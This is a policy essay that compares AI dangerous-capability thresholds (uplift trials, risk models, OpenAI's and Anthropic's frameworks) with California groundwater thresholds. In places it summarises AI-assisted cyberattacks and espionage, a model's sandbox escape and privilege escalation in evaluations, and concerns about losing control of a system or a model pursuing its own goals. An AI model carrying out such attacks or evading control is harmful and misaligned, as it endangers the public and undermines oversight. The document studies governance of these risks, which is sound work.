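Novices working only at a computer gained much more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a trial with 57 of them, and AI made their answers 4.16 times as accurate, according to a comparison of studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Both trials used models of about the same generation, so the difference probably has more to do with the tasks than with the AI. Accuracy on questions is a different measure from success in the laboratory, and the laboratory result is imprecise, but a regulator who relied on the computer-based figure would probably have overestimated how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory. If AI rules had California's condition on proxies, a developer who wanted to rely on a test score would need evidence from trials like these that the score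 correlates with what people can do.

These trials are expensive and slow. The laboratory trial took roughly 22,000 hours of participants' paid time. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a comparable trial on cyberattacks, which the research organisation ran for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 participants over about five months. Hong and colleagues published the laboratory trial's results in February 2026, six months after the laboratory work ended, and by then newer models had appeared.

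Trials are also proxies. Participants in the biology trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into a complete project, and the virus was one that researchers use routinely. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes the "serious ethical constraints" on anything more realistic. A trial with beginners also does not measure how much a model would help a trained virologist.

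### Incidents

A regulator could instead count the harm that AI has already helped to cause. Collecting reports costs less than running a trial, and it avoids disputes about whether the test was realistic. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them within a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. These cases are good evidence of what attackers can do with AI, but a regulator gets such evidence only after the harm has occurred.

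The records are patchy, however. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop pointed out that developers tend to publicise successes more than failures, and that reports often omit which tools an attacker used. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI helped to find a flaw. As attackers start using AI for everything, it will also get harder to estimate how well they would have done without it.

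Counting incidents works best for harms that are frequent and survivable, such as dry wells and most cyberattacks. With an engineered pandemic, the first incident might be the catastrophe, so a count of zero is weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Which thresholds experts prefer

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi et al., 2025) asked experts in autumn 2024 which kinds of threshold there should be. The survey, run jointly by researchers at Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, went to 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts. 166 took part, though only about 115 answered the last questions. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), average support was 1.13 for capability thresholds, 1.07 for risk thresholds, 1.01 for red lines and 0.28 for compute thresholds. A risk threshold here is a tolerated probability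 of a harm of a given severity.

The low figure for compute hides a disagreement between participants from the private sector and everyone else. Private-sector participants averaged −0.17 and the others 0.79 when asked whether compute should help to identify models for closer scrutiny. People in industry may know better how poorly compute predicts danger, but some of them also work for companies that would face the scrutiny.

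Participants supported risk thresholds in principle but were cautious about using them in practice. They agreed that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23), and they averaged 0.00 on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically determine the decision. The statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56), which is a difficulty for risk thresholds because outsiders can check a test score much more easily than a probability. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea at all, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were.

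### From a tolerated risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to use risk without relying on it for every decision. A company, or preferably a regulator, would:

1. State the tolerated risk, as a probability of a particular harm over a particular period.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the ways in which an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance, and make that the capability threshold.
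4. Choose safeguards that would bring the risk of a more capable model back within the tolerance.

The developer would then test each new model against the capability threshold, which is easier than estimating the risk from scratch. Other industries already use risk thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator, for instance, treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

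The arithmetic is simple enough to follow with invented numbers. Suppose a government will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and that 50 groups a year attempt one. When the chances are this small, it can divide the tolerance by the number of attempts:

(1 in 10,000) ÷ 50 = 2 in a million

Each attempt's chance of success must therefore be no more than 2 in a million. If the chance without AI is 1 in a million, the capability threshold belongs at the point where a model would double it.

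If there are 200 attempts a year, the allowance for each falls to 0.5 in a million, which is less than the chance of success without AI. The risk is then over the limit even without AI, so no uplift is tolerable.

This treats the tolerance as a limit on the total risk. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit only the risk that AI adds. The same inputs then give more permissive answers:

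| Attempts a year | Tolerance per attempt | Most that AI may do if the limit covers total risk | Most that AI may do if the limit covers only added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 in a million | Double the chance of success | Triple it |
| 100 | 1 in a million | Nothing | Double it |
| 200 | 0.5 in a million | Nothing | Raise it by half |

A developer and a regulator could agree on every number and still disagree about whether a model may be released if they read "tolerated risk" differently. The row for 100 attempts also matters for a government that started with 50. If a model makes biological attacks look feasible enough that twice as many groups try, the extra attempts alone use up the whole allowance under a limit on total risk, even if the model doesn't improve any group's chances of success.

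The last step is to account for safeguards. In the example with 50 attempts and a limit on total risk, if a filter stops nine in ten groups from getting any help, those nine still have a 1 in a million chance each. The average stays within 2 in a million as long as the model makes the tenth group no more than 11 times as likely to succeed. A much more capable model would then be acceptable, provided the filter works as well as the developer thinks and the blocked groups do not find a way around it.

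### Whether anyone can know the inputs

The tolerance is a political choice, and regulators have chosen very differently. Koessler and colleagues cite limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. British authorities consider a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities set the limit 100,000 times lower, at 1 in a billion, for fixed installations and tunnels. Experts at a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris warned that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it, according to an OECD blog post also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

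Intelligence agencies might know how many attempts are made, but the people who know what the models can do work at the AI companies. The chance that an attempt succeeds without AI is even harder to establish. If it is around one in a million, no trial could measure it directly, because researchers would need millions of participants to see a few successes. Analysts have to break an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. If there are five steps and the analyst estimates each probability at twice its true value, the result is too high by a factor of 32.

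Multiplying also assumes that the steps are unrelated, which is rarely true of AI, since a model that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at the others. In their paper on cyber threats, Jackson and colleagues propose handling this with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which influence which and a table of probabilities for each. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack has two laboratory steps and a new model has a 20 percent chance of giving good advice. With good advice a user succeeds at each step half the time, and with poor advice 5 percent of the time. The average chance of success at each step is 14 percent, so treating the steps as unrelated gives a 2 percent chance of completing both. A network that calculates the good-advice and poor-advice cases separately gives about 5 percent. If a later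 test raises the chance of good advice to 60 percent, the estimate rises to about 15 percent.

That ability to take in new evidence is the main attraction. Jackson and colleagues object to thresholds that treat a model as dangerous above a cut-off and safe below it, and prefer a probability that changes as evidence arrives. Their worked example is phishing, which has plenty of data. When data are sparse, the numbers in the tables still come from expert opinion. The tables also grow quickly as analysts add influences, and a standard network cannot represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

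Experts at the risk-modelling workshop acknowledged that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, the way an insurer can check a flood model against past floods. They also noted that small changes in a doubtful assumption can produce large changes in the result. Many current models cover only some of the possible routes to disaster, so their results are a lower bound, but a safety threshold needs an upper bound. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues are more hopeful about using several models side by side, because two models may disagree about the total damage and still agree on which safeguard would reduce it most.

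Koessler and colleagues accept most of this and conclude that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds but not determine them. That seems right for now. If a developer calls a doubling of the risk acceptable, working through the chain at least requires it to state how many attempts it expects and how often they would fail anyway. Others can then dispute those figures.

Even if everyone agreed on the inputs, someone would still have to determine whether a given model had crossed the limit. If the inputs had put the limit at a doubling, a regulator could not have ruled out that the models of mid-2025 exceeded it, because the range of estimates from the laboratory trial extends past a doubling. The rule would have to specify whether a model counts as over the limit when the evidence is this uncertain.

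## Setting the number: what California's reviewers accepted and rejected

Several local groundwater agencies set poor thresholds, mostly because they started from how much water people planned to pump. They had well records and past water levels, which should have made the choice fairly easy.

Under section 354.28 of the California Code of Regulations, the minimum threshold for falling water levels must be the level at which a loss of supply at a particular place may lead to undesirable results. The agency must explain why it chose that number and how it affects users, and qualify the number according to how well the agency understands the basin.

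The section also requires the agency to support a water-level threshold with the rate of past decline and projected water use, so the agency can use a forecast as evidence. A forecast can show when the water is likely to reach a harmful level, but the agency has to determine separately which level is harmful.

Suppose that an area has ten household wells, which are 120, 150, 180, 200, 220, 250, 280, 300, 350 and 400 feet deep, and that the water is now 140 feet down. The shallowest well is already dry. One agency works back from the harm. It wants no more wells to fail, so it sets the limit at 145 feet, which leaves one well dry. Another agency forecasts that pumping will lower the water by 6 feet a year for 20 years, and makes the result its limit:

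140 + (6 × 20) = 260 feet

At 260 feet, six of the ten wells are dry.

Even the harm-based limit is a little optimistic, because at 145 feet the 150-foot well would have only five feet of water left, perhaps too little for its pump. But the forecast-based limit becomes more lenient the more people pump. If the water were forecast to fall 10 feet a year, that limit would move down to 340 feet, and eight wells would be dry. The harm-based limit would stay at 145 feet, because the wells would be no deeper than before. As long as pumping went to plan, the water would not pass the forecast-based limit within the 20 years, however many wells failed.

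### Six plans for one basin

The Tule subbasin, whose plans the Department rejected in 2023, has examples of both methods. Its local agencies share a computer model of the groundwater. According to Alpaugh GSA (2022), one of the seven agencies, the model covers 2020 to 2070 and includes every agency's planned projects. The agencies used it to assess whether those projects would make the basin sustainable and how each agency's actions would affect water levels elsewhere, which is a sensible use of a model. But five of the six plans also based their minimum thresholds on the forecast levels, and four of those relied on the forecast alone.

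A threshold of this kind has some use as a warning to the agency. The forecast assumes that all the planned projects succeed, so if some fail, the water level will probably drop below the threshold. But that would show only that the plan was behind schedule. Hundreds of wells could fail without triggering the warning if the forecast had allowed for a decline that deep.

The fifth agency, Delano-Earlimart, also compared the forecast levels with the depths of the wells in its area and with the sections of each well that let water in. It then raised the thresholds where they would have caused unacceptable harm. The new thresholds were higher than those in its 2020 plan at every monitoring site. By its own count, the number of wells affected fell from 90 to 28.

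Tri-County, the agency behind the sixth plan, based its thresholds on protecting wells. For the upper aquifer, it looked up well depths in the state's database and set thresholds that would protect 90 percent of the wells there, counting farm and industrial wells along with household ones. The lower aquifer lies beneath a layer of clay, and a well may become unusable if the water drops below the top of that layer. Tri-County therefore set its thresholds above the clay, allowing 100 feet for a large pump drawing down the water around it.

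The California Department of Water Resources still criticised Tri-County for not explaining how it chose the threshold for the upper aquifer. The criticism was fair, because a level that protects 90 percent of wells leaves the shallowest 10 percent unprotected, and their owners are entitled to know why Tri-County did not choose 95 percent or 80.

When the Department listed the plans whose thresholds did not mark a depletion of supply, it named the four that went no further than a forecast and left out Delano-Earlimart and Tri-County. All six still failed because the Department assesses a basin's plans together. It also objected that the agencies were still using different data and methods, which the law does not allow within a single basin. In its *Incomplete Determination of the 2020 Groundwater Sustainability Plans*, the Department also faulted Kern County agencies for using "disparate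 methods" to set thresholds across one subbasin.

### Counting wells after choosing the number

The four agencies that relied on the forecast could not claim ignorance of the consequences, because they had taken part in the count that found 776 wells at risk, about one in five of the 3,622 examined. Most of the 776 were household wells, and only 149 were farm wells. Nearly three-quarters of the 776 were in the Eastern Tule agency's area.

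The count of 3,622 wells excluded another 568 that the agencies estimated had already gone dry by January 2015. With those included, about a third of the basin's 4,190 wells of known depth would be affected if water levels fell to the thresholds. The California Department of Water Resources also doubted the 2015 estimate, because the agencies had taken that date's water levels from their model and had not shown that they matched measured levels.

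Delano-Earlimart had used well depths to change its thresholds. The other four kept theirs largely as they were, so their count only described the damage and did not limit it. This is the missing "nexus" the Department objected to. It also still found no evidence that the agencies had considered water users' interests when setting the thresholds. The California Department of Water Resources (2022) had made a similar objection to a plan for Cuyama Valley, outside the San Joaquin Valley, because the plan did not justify its thresholds or explain how they would affect users.

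The Tule agencies did better on water quality, where they could use other regulators' standards. Their first plans had used a ten-year running average of contamination, which the Department questioned. The revised plans set the threshold at the legal limit for drinking water wherever a monitoring well was in a town, near a public water system or in an area where people mostly drank the groundwater. These limits covered nine contaminants, including arsenic and nitrate. In farming areas, the agencies used existing standards for irrigation water, and where both standards applied, they used the stricter one. If a site had already exceeded the standard, the threshold was the concentration from before SGMA.

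The Department accepted this. Health regulators had already studied how much arsenic is harmful and defended a number in public, so the local agencies did not have to. No such standard existed for how far a water table may fall. AI developers mostly lack such standards too. For example, no regulator has established how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

### Leaving wells out of the count

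The Tulare Lake agencies tried both methods in turn. In their 2020 plan, they projected water levels assuming "business as usual" pumping and no new projects, and set the minimum thresholds 50 feet below their goals for 2040. On average, the thresholds were 73 feet below the levels measured in 2017. The agencies did not estimate how many wells would go dry.

The California Department of Water Resources told the agencies to stop relying on "a projection of continued groundwater level and storage decline", according to its *Groundwater Sustainability Plan Assessment Staff Report* (2023). It told them to work from a harmful loss of supply instead, and to document how the thresholds would affect water users. The agencies responded in 2022 by switching to a method based on the depths of wells and aquifers, but the Department rejected that plan too.

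Part of the reason was which wells the agencies counted. For the middle of the basin's three aquifers, roughly 100 to 700 feet down, they set thresholds that they said would protect 90 percent of household and public supply wells. But they first excluded 627 of the 2,048 wells, those drilled before 2000 and less than 200 feet deep, reasoning that owners had probably abandoned them, deepened them or stopped using them. That must be true of some, but the agencies had also written that a well in the basin can last up to 30 years, and the Department asked why they had chosen a cutoff of about 22 years.

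Leaving out shallow wells can have a large effect. In the ten-well example, an agency that ignored the three wells less than 200 feet deep could set its limit at 195 feet and report that it had protected every well it counted. But three of the ten wells would be dry at that limit, compared with one at the original limit of 145 feet.

The new Tulare Lake thresholds were mostly lower than the old ones. In the middle aquifer, they averaged about 65 feet below historical lows, ranging from 82 feet above the low at one site to 319 feet below it at another. In the deep aquifer, they averaged about 169 feet below. Most of the lows dated from after 2015, so the plan would have let water levels fall well below the worst that users had recently experienced.

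The agencies set the threshold for the shallow aquifer at its floor, so it could drain completely without crossing the limit. They argued that this aquifer was unreliable and had often run dry before, and that the cause was a lack of new water rather than pumping. The California Department of Water Resources was not convinced. Some of the monitoring records had gaps of up to ten years, and others suggested that any drying was only local. The agencies had also proposed to restrict farm pumping near clusters of household wells, which would make little sense if pumping had no effect. By the agencies' own figures, 956 wells relied on the shallow aquifer, 377 of them for household or public supply.

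In 2024, staff at the State Water Resources Control Board made their own count of the wells that would be dry if groundwater fell to the thresholds. They mapped the thresholds as a continuous surface and compared it with the depth of each well in the state's database. Of the 2,080 household wells with enough information, 650 (31 percent) would go dry, as would 12 of the 53 public supply wells. The staff thought these counts were probably too low because the database is incomplete.

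The agencies had started from well depths, as reviewers wanted, but their thresholds would still leave nearly a third of household wells dry. A harm-based method can fail to protect people whose harm it doesn't count. Reviewers found the problem because the state had its own well records, so they could repeat the calculation with the missing wells included.

### How common low thresholds are

Two teams of outside researchers have looked at thresholds more widely than the reviewers' reports on failed plans, which are not a fair sample of California. Perrone, Rohde and colleagues (2023) examined 108 plans from across the state in *Stakeholder integration predicts better outcomes from groundwater sustainability policy*. For each household and farm well, they looked for a monitoring site within a mile and a half and compared the well's depth with the minimum threshold there. They counted a well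 as protected if it reached below the threshold, and judged 63 percent of household wells and 60 percent of farm wells to be unprotected.

Those figures are less alarming than they sound, because the team automatically counted a well as unprotected if it had no monitoring site nearby, and about half of all wells had none. Among the household wells with a site nearby, about three-quarters were deep enough to keep their water at the threshold. When the team extended the distance that counted as nearby to about two and a half miles, the share of all household wells counted as protected rose from 37 to 59 percent. Some of the co-authors work for environmental and consumer groups that campaign on water, such as Clean Water Action, though the team published its sensitivity tests along with the main result.

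Perrone and colleagues' reading of the plans does not depend on a choice of distance. Agencies had set thresholds specifically to protect wells or ecosystems in only 26 of the 108 plans (24 percent). The rest used other methods, such as taking the lowest water level on record. Perrone and colleagues also scored each plan on how far it took household well owners into account, from consulting them to planning actions that would help them. The highest-scoring third of plans protected an average of 47 percent of household wells, compared with 26 percent for the lowest-scoring third. This is a correlation, and agencies that already wanted to protect households may have been readier to consult them.

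Bostic, Mendez-Barrientos and colleagues (2023), in *Thousands of domestic and public supply wells face failure*, compared thresholds directly with a forecast. They collected the thresholds at 1,474 monitoring wells from 60 plans in the Central Valley, which includes the San Joaquin Valley. On average, these were nearly 80 feet below the water levels of 2019. The team then took an earlier projection of where the water would be in 2040 if it went on falling as it had from 2008 to 2017. It compared the median threshold in each of 35 subbasins with that projection:

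| Median threshold compared with the projection for 2040 | Subbasins |
|---|---|
| More than 50 feet higher (more protective) | 6 |
| Within 50 feet | 21 |
| More than 50 feet lower (less protective) | 8 |

In most subbasins, then, the agencies set a limit close to the level the water would have reached without one. The comparison somewhat favors the plans, because the researchers used the steepest of three available projections, which was based on unusually dry years. A threshold that matched this projection would be lower than the level projected from more ordinary years.

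Bostic and colleagues estimated that 9,285 household wells, nearly a third of those they could analyse, would be partly or fully out of the water if groundwater fell to every threshold at once. About 18 percent would be completely dry. This is a worst case rather than a prediction, since an agency can set a low threshold and still keep the water far above it. The team also left out wells built before 1990, assuming many no longer worked, so the true number at risk could be higher.

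### The case for lower thresholds

The agencies mainly argued that farms need time. If pumping in an overdrafted basin had to drop to the sustainable amount at once, many farmers would have to leave land unplanted and some would go out of business. SGMA allows 20 years for the change, so the Tule agencies based their definition of harm on the levels needed for "continued pumping during the transitional period of temporary overdraft".

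Bostic and colleagues estimated that about 1,400 fewer household wells would go completely dry if water levels across the Central Valley fell by 70 feet instead of 80 from their 2019 level. They acknowledged that stricter thresholds would give farms less time to adjust.

In its instructions to the Tulare Lake agencies, the California Department of Water Resources allowed thresholds below current water levels if the agencies explained how the decline would affect users and whether they had planned anything to deal with it. If they had planned nothing, they had to explain why. The agencies could argue that the losses were reasonable, but they had to describe them first.

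A long transition also probably does not require a low threshold. The State Water Board's *Tulare Lake Subbasin Probationary Hearing Final Staff Report Appendix A* (2024) refers to interim milestones, the targets that agencies must set at five-year intervals on the way to their goals. An agency could set its threshold at the level where wells start to fail and use the milestones to show how it would get back above that level by 2040. Some wells would still go dry in the meantime, but the agency would have to record them as a harm it had yet to end, whereas under a forecast-based threshold they would count as acceptable.

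Reviewers also doubted that the transition would end on time. The Tule agencies' own water budget showed pumping still above the sustainable amount after 2040 and water levels still falling at many monitoring sites. In Tulare Lake, the agencies estimated the overdraft at about 74,000 acre-feet a year, using a period that excluded the two most recent droughts. They planned to eliminate the overdraft mainly with 137,000 acre-feet a year of additional supply, but staff at the State Water Resources Control Board found that they had not shown where the water would come from. Rights to the local rivers were generally already taken. The remaining 44,000 acre-feet depended on farmers volunteering to use less water.

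The agencies also argued that they could repair the damage. SGMA does not require repair programmes, but many agencies have offered them alongside thresholds that let the water fall further. This makes some economic sense. In the ten-well example, the forecast-based limit dries up five more wells. At an invented price of $40,000 for each deeper replacement, replacing them would cost $200,000. Twenty years of extra pumping could easily be worth more than that to the farms, so they could pay for the new wells and still gain.

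The main change in the Tule agencies' revised plans was an offer of this kind. The agencies said their thresholds protected "the majority" of users and promised that each agency would adopt a programme to help the rest, such as owners of shallow household wells. Help could include deepening a well or drilling a new one. The California Department of Water Resources welcomed the idea but found that the agencies had not said under what conditions they would act. The programme appeared to depend on owners applying after their wells had failed.

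In Tulare Lake, the agencies said they were "potentially willing" to help with up to 177 household and public supply wells in the middle aquifer and along the Kings River. For the shallow aquifer, they promised only to consider measures such as deepening wells. Staff at the State Water Resources Control Board asked for clear triggers, eligibility rules and a funding source. They also warned that a deeper well can draw contaminated water that the owner cannot drink.

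Agencies that made a firmer commitment still had to justify their thresholds. Those in the Chowchilla subbasin formally agreed to fund a repair programme starting no later than January 2023. The Chowchilla Subbasin GSAs' *Matrix Deficiencies and GSP Revisions* (2022) nevertheless listed, among the items for them to address, the reasoning behind thresholds they had set in coordination with the programme. This seems right, because the cost of repairs depends on the threshold, and an agency that has not worked out how many wells will fail cannot know whether its fund is large enough.

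Repair programmes would also be a poor reason to set lenient thresholds for the worst AI risks. A developer might reasonably promise to compensate victims of fraud or a brief network failure, and an insurer could help estimate the cost. But compensation could not reverse the deaths from an engineered pandemic, and the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

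## Setting the threshold: how AI developers define dangerous capabilities

AI developers have nothing like California's well records, but staff at OpenAI still start with a harm, as the Department wanted the Tule agencies to do. They write a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to a disaster, and then describe the capabilities the model would need. They usually don't give a number or a test that an outsider could apply.

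### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat with no precedent. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical it requires safeguards during development too, and promises to halt further development until it has specified what they should be. Slightly condensed, the definitions are:

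| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cyberattack | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
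| AI research | Has as much effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

Only the last entry gives a numerical measure of capability. OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks, which implies that the same advance would take about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

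The definition of High for biology includes some of the detail missing from the Global Call's example line on weapons. It specifies whom the model might help, a novice with "a basic relevant technical background", and a fixed comparison date, 2021. But OpenAI does not explain "meaningful". If a model raised a novice's chance of success from one in a million to two in a million, the risk would double, and nobody could tell from the framework whether that increase was meaningful.

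Another clause weakens the effect of the fixed baseline. If a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax the safeguards it requires at a threshold without moving the threshold itself. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

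Anthropic has also set thresholds for users more capable than the novice in OpenAI's threshold. In March 2025 it added one for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). A model could greatly help a novice without reaching this threshold, because a state programme already has laboratories and trained staff. In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

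### What would count as crossing the line

OpenAI has numerical thresholds but does not publish them in its framework. Before releasing a model, staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have reached High or Critical. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. Staff can follow up with more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework does not describe the tests in detail.

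OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but passing them does not prove that a model has it. For example, a model that cannot troubleshoot a simple laboratory procedure is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult one, but a model that can might still fail at other steps.

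The most detailed public example of a crossing is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical for cyberattack. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the main evidence:

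- Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, which had come to light between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unknown flaws along the way.
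- In assessments led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control from an ordinary user's account.

The perfect score is the least useful of these results. ExploitBench uses known flaws, but that part of the Critical definition is about unknown ones, so the score would not have met the definition even without contamination. The assessments come much closer to meeting it. However, OpenAI describes successful attacks on one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems, a number OpenAI has never specified. OpenAI was probably right to be cautious, but it could have made the opposite decision with the same wording and evidence.

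In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still promising an update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), two weeks before it announced that Astra had reached that level.

### Whether the thresholds were worked back from harm

OpenAI states the harm it fears beside each of its thresholds for biology and cyberattack. For example, it says beside the Critical level for biology that a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones "could cause millions of deaths". The four Tule plans that relied on a forecast did not link their thresholds to harm in this way. However, OpenAI explains the link only in words, and a change it made in 2026 suggests that nobody had calculated where the thresholds should be.

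The *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, it includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI was following California's SB 53, which also counts serious injuries towards the 50, whereas OpenAI's figure counts only deaths, though the word "including" leaves its definition open. The new threshold is at least 20 times lower for deaths and at least 100 times lower for money. Yet the top two of the new document's three tiers for biological weapons repeat the older document's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word, and the corresponding tiers for cyberattack are very close.

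In the ten-well example, this would be like an agency deciding to tolerate one dry well instead of six but leaving its limit at 260 feet. Keeping the same threshold could make sense, because help that lets a novice make a known biological agent might put 50 lives at risk about as readily as 5,000. OpenAI does not make that argument, but it does explain that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because one is for complying with the law and the other is for its own practices.

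The thresholds for AI research are less directly tied to harm. OpenAI treats High as an early sign that AI may be starting to speed up its own development, and wants to have made progress on safety and security by then. High is therefore more like one of SGMA's interim milestones than a minimum threshold. The company fears that at Critical, new abilities would appear faster than its staff could spot and manage the risks, including losing control of the system. That is a reason to set a limit somewhere, but OpenAI does not explain why it should be a fifth of the time rather than a third.

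Anthropic has chosen a much lower multiple for a similar danger, a doubling of the pace of progress measured against 2018 to 2024. At double the 2024 pace, OpenAI's 20-week step would take ten weeks, but OpenAI's numerical test requires it to take four. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the thresholds use different baselines and trigger different actions. Still, a company could cross Anthropic's threshold and remain far short of OpenAI's numerical one.

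OpenAI also leaves some dangers without thresholds. It tracks a capability closely only if, among other conditions, someone can build tests that closely reflect its potential for severe harm. In 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting and partly because of physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories to the EU Code must always assess. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for this risk than testing beforehand.

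That may be sensible for those two risks, but a condition of this kind could exclude the dangers that people understand least. California, by contrast, requires local agencies to set a limit for river depletion even though they can only estimate the depletion.

### Three years of one Anthropic threshold

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its rules or weakening them. Anthropic publishes such a record, so readers can follow its threshold for AI research through most of its revisions.

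The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, had no separate threshold like today's. Its tests covered autonomy in general, using a placeholder list of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. It also mentioned a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before further scaling produced a dangerous model.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that version and admitted several shortfalls. Its staff had switched to what they considered better autonomy tasks without updating the policy. In one domain they had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Their methods could not support confident predictions of that kind, so they relied on rough ones. Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed testers are worse at bringing out a model's full ability. That is plausible, but the change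 also made checks less frequent.

Some readers saw the new policy as a retreat from tests fixed in advance. A commenter in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* replied that the old policy had never specified any test in full detail. The new policy was also incomplete, because Anthropic was still working out which capabilities would require the level of safeguards after the one it was then preparing.

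In March 2025, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the rate of scaling. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic could still release a model that had passed either threshold if the required safeguards were in place.

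In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, which described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The thresholds now appeared in a section of recommendations for the whole industry.

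This change probably loosened the threshold. A model could do everything an entry-level researcher does without doubling the pace of progress, because senior researchers' judgement and the supply of computing power would still limit it. Anthropic also changed the line just as its models were getting close to it, which looks bad. In Anthropic's defence, crossing the old line would have required a written case for how the company had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the line.

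In April 2026 the company clarified what had to double. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could refer either to progress in AI capabilities or to the productivity of researchers. Anthropic meant the former. The difference can be large. Suppose that half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from bigger computing budgets. If AI doubles what researchers get done, total progress rises by only half:

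(0.5 × 2) + 0.5 = 1.5

For total progress to double, researchers would have to get three times as much done:

(0.5 × 3) + 0.5 = 2

Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance. That is fair if Anthropic had always meant total progress, but the threshold had two possible readings, and Anthropic chose the one that takes longer to reach. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes since the previous report.

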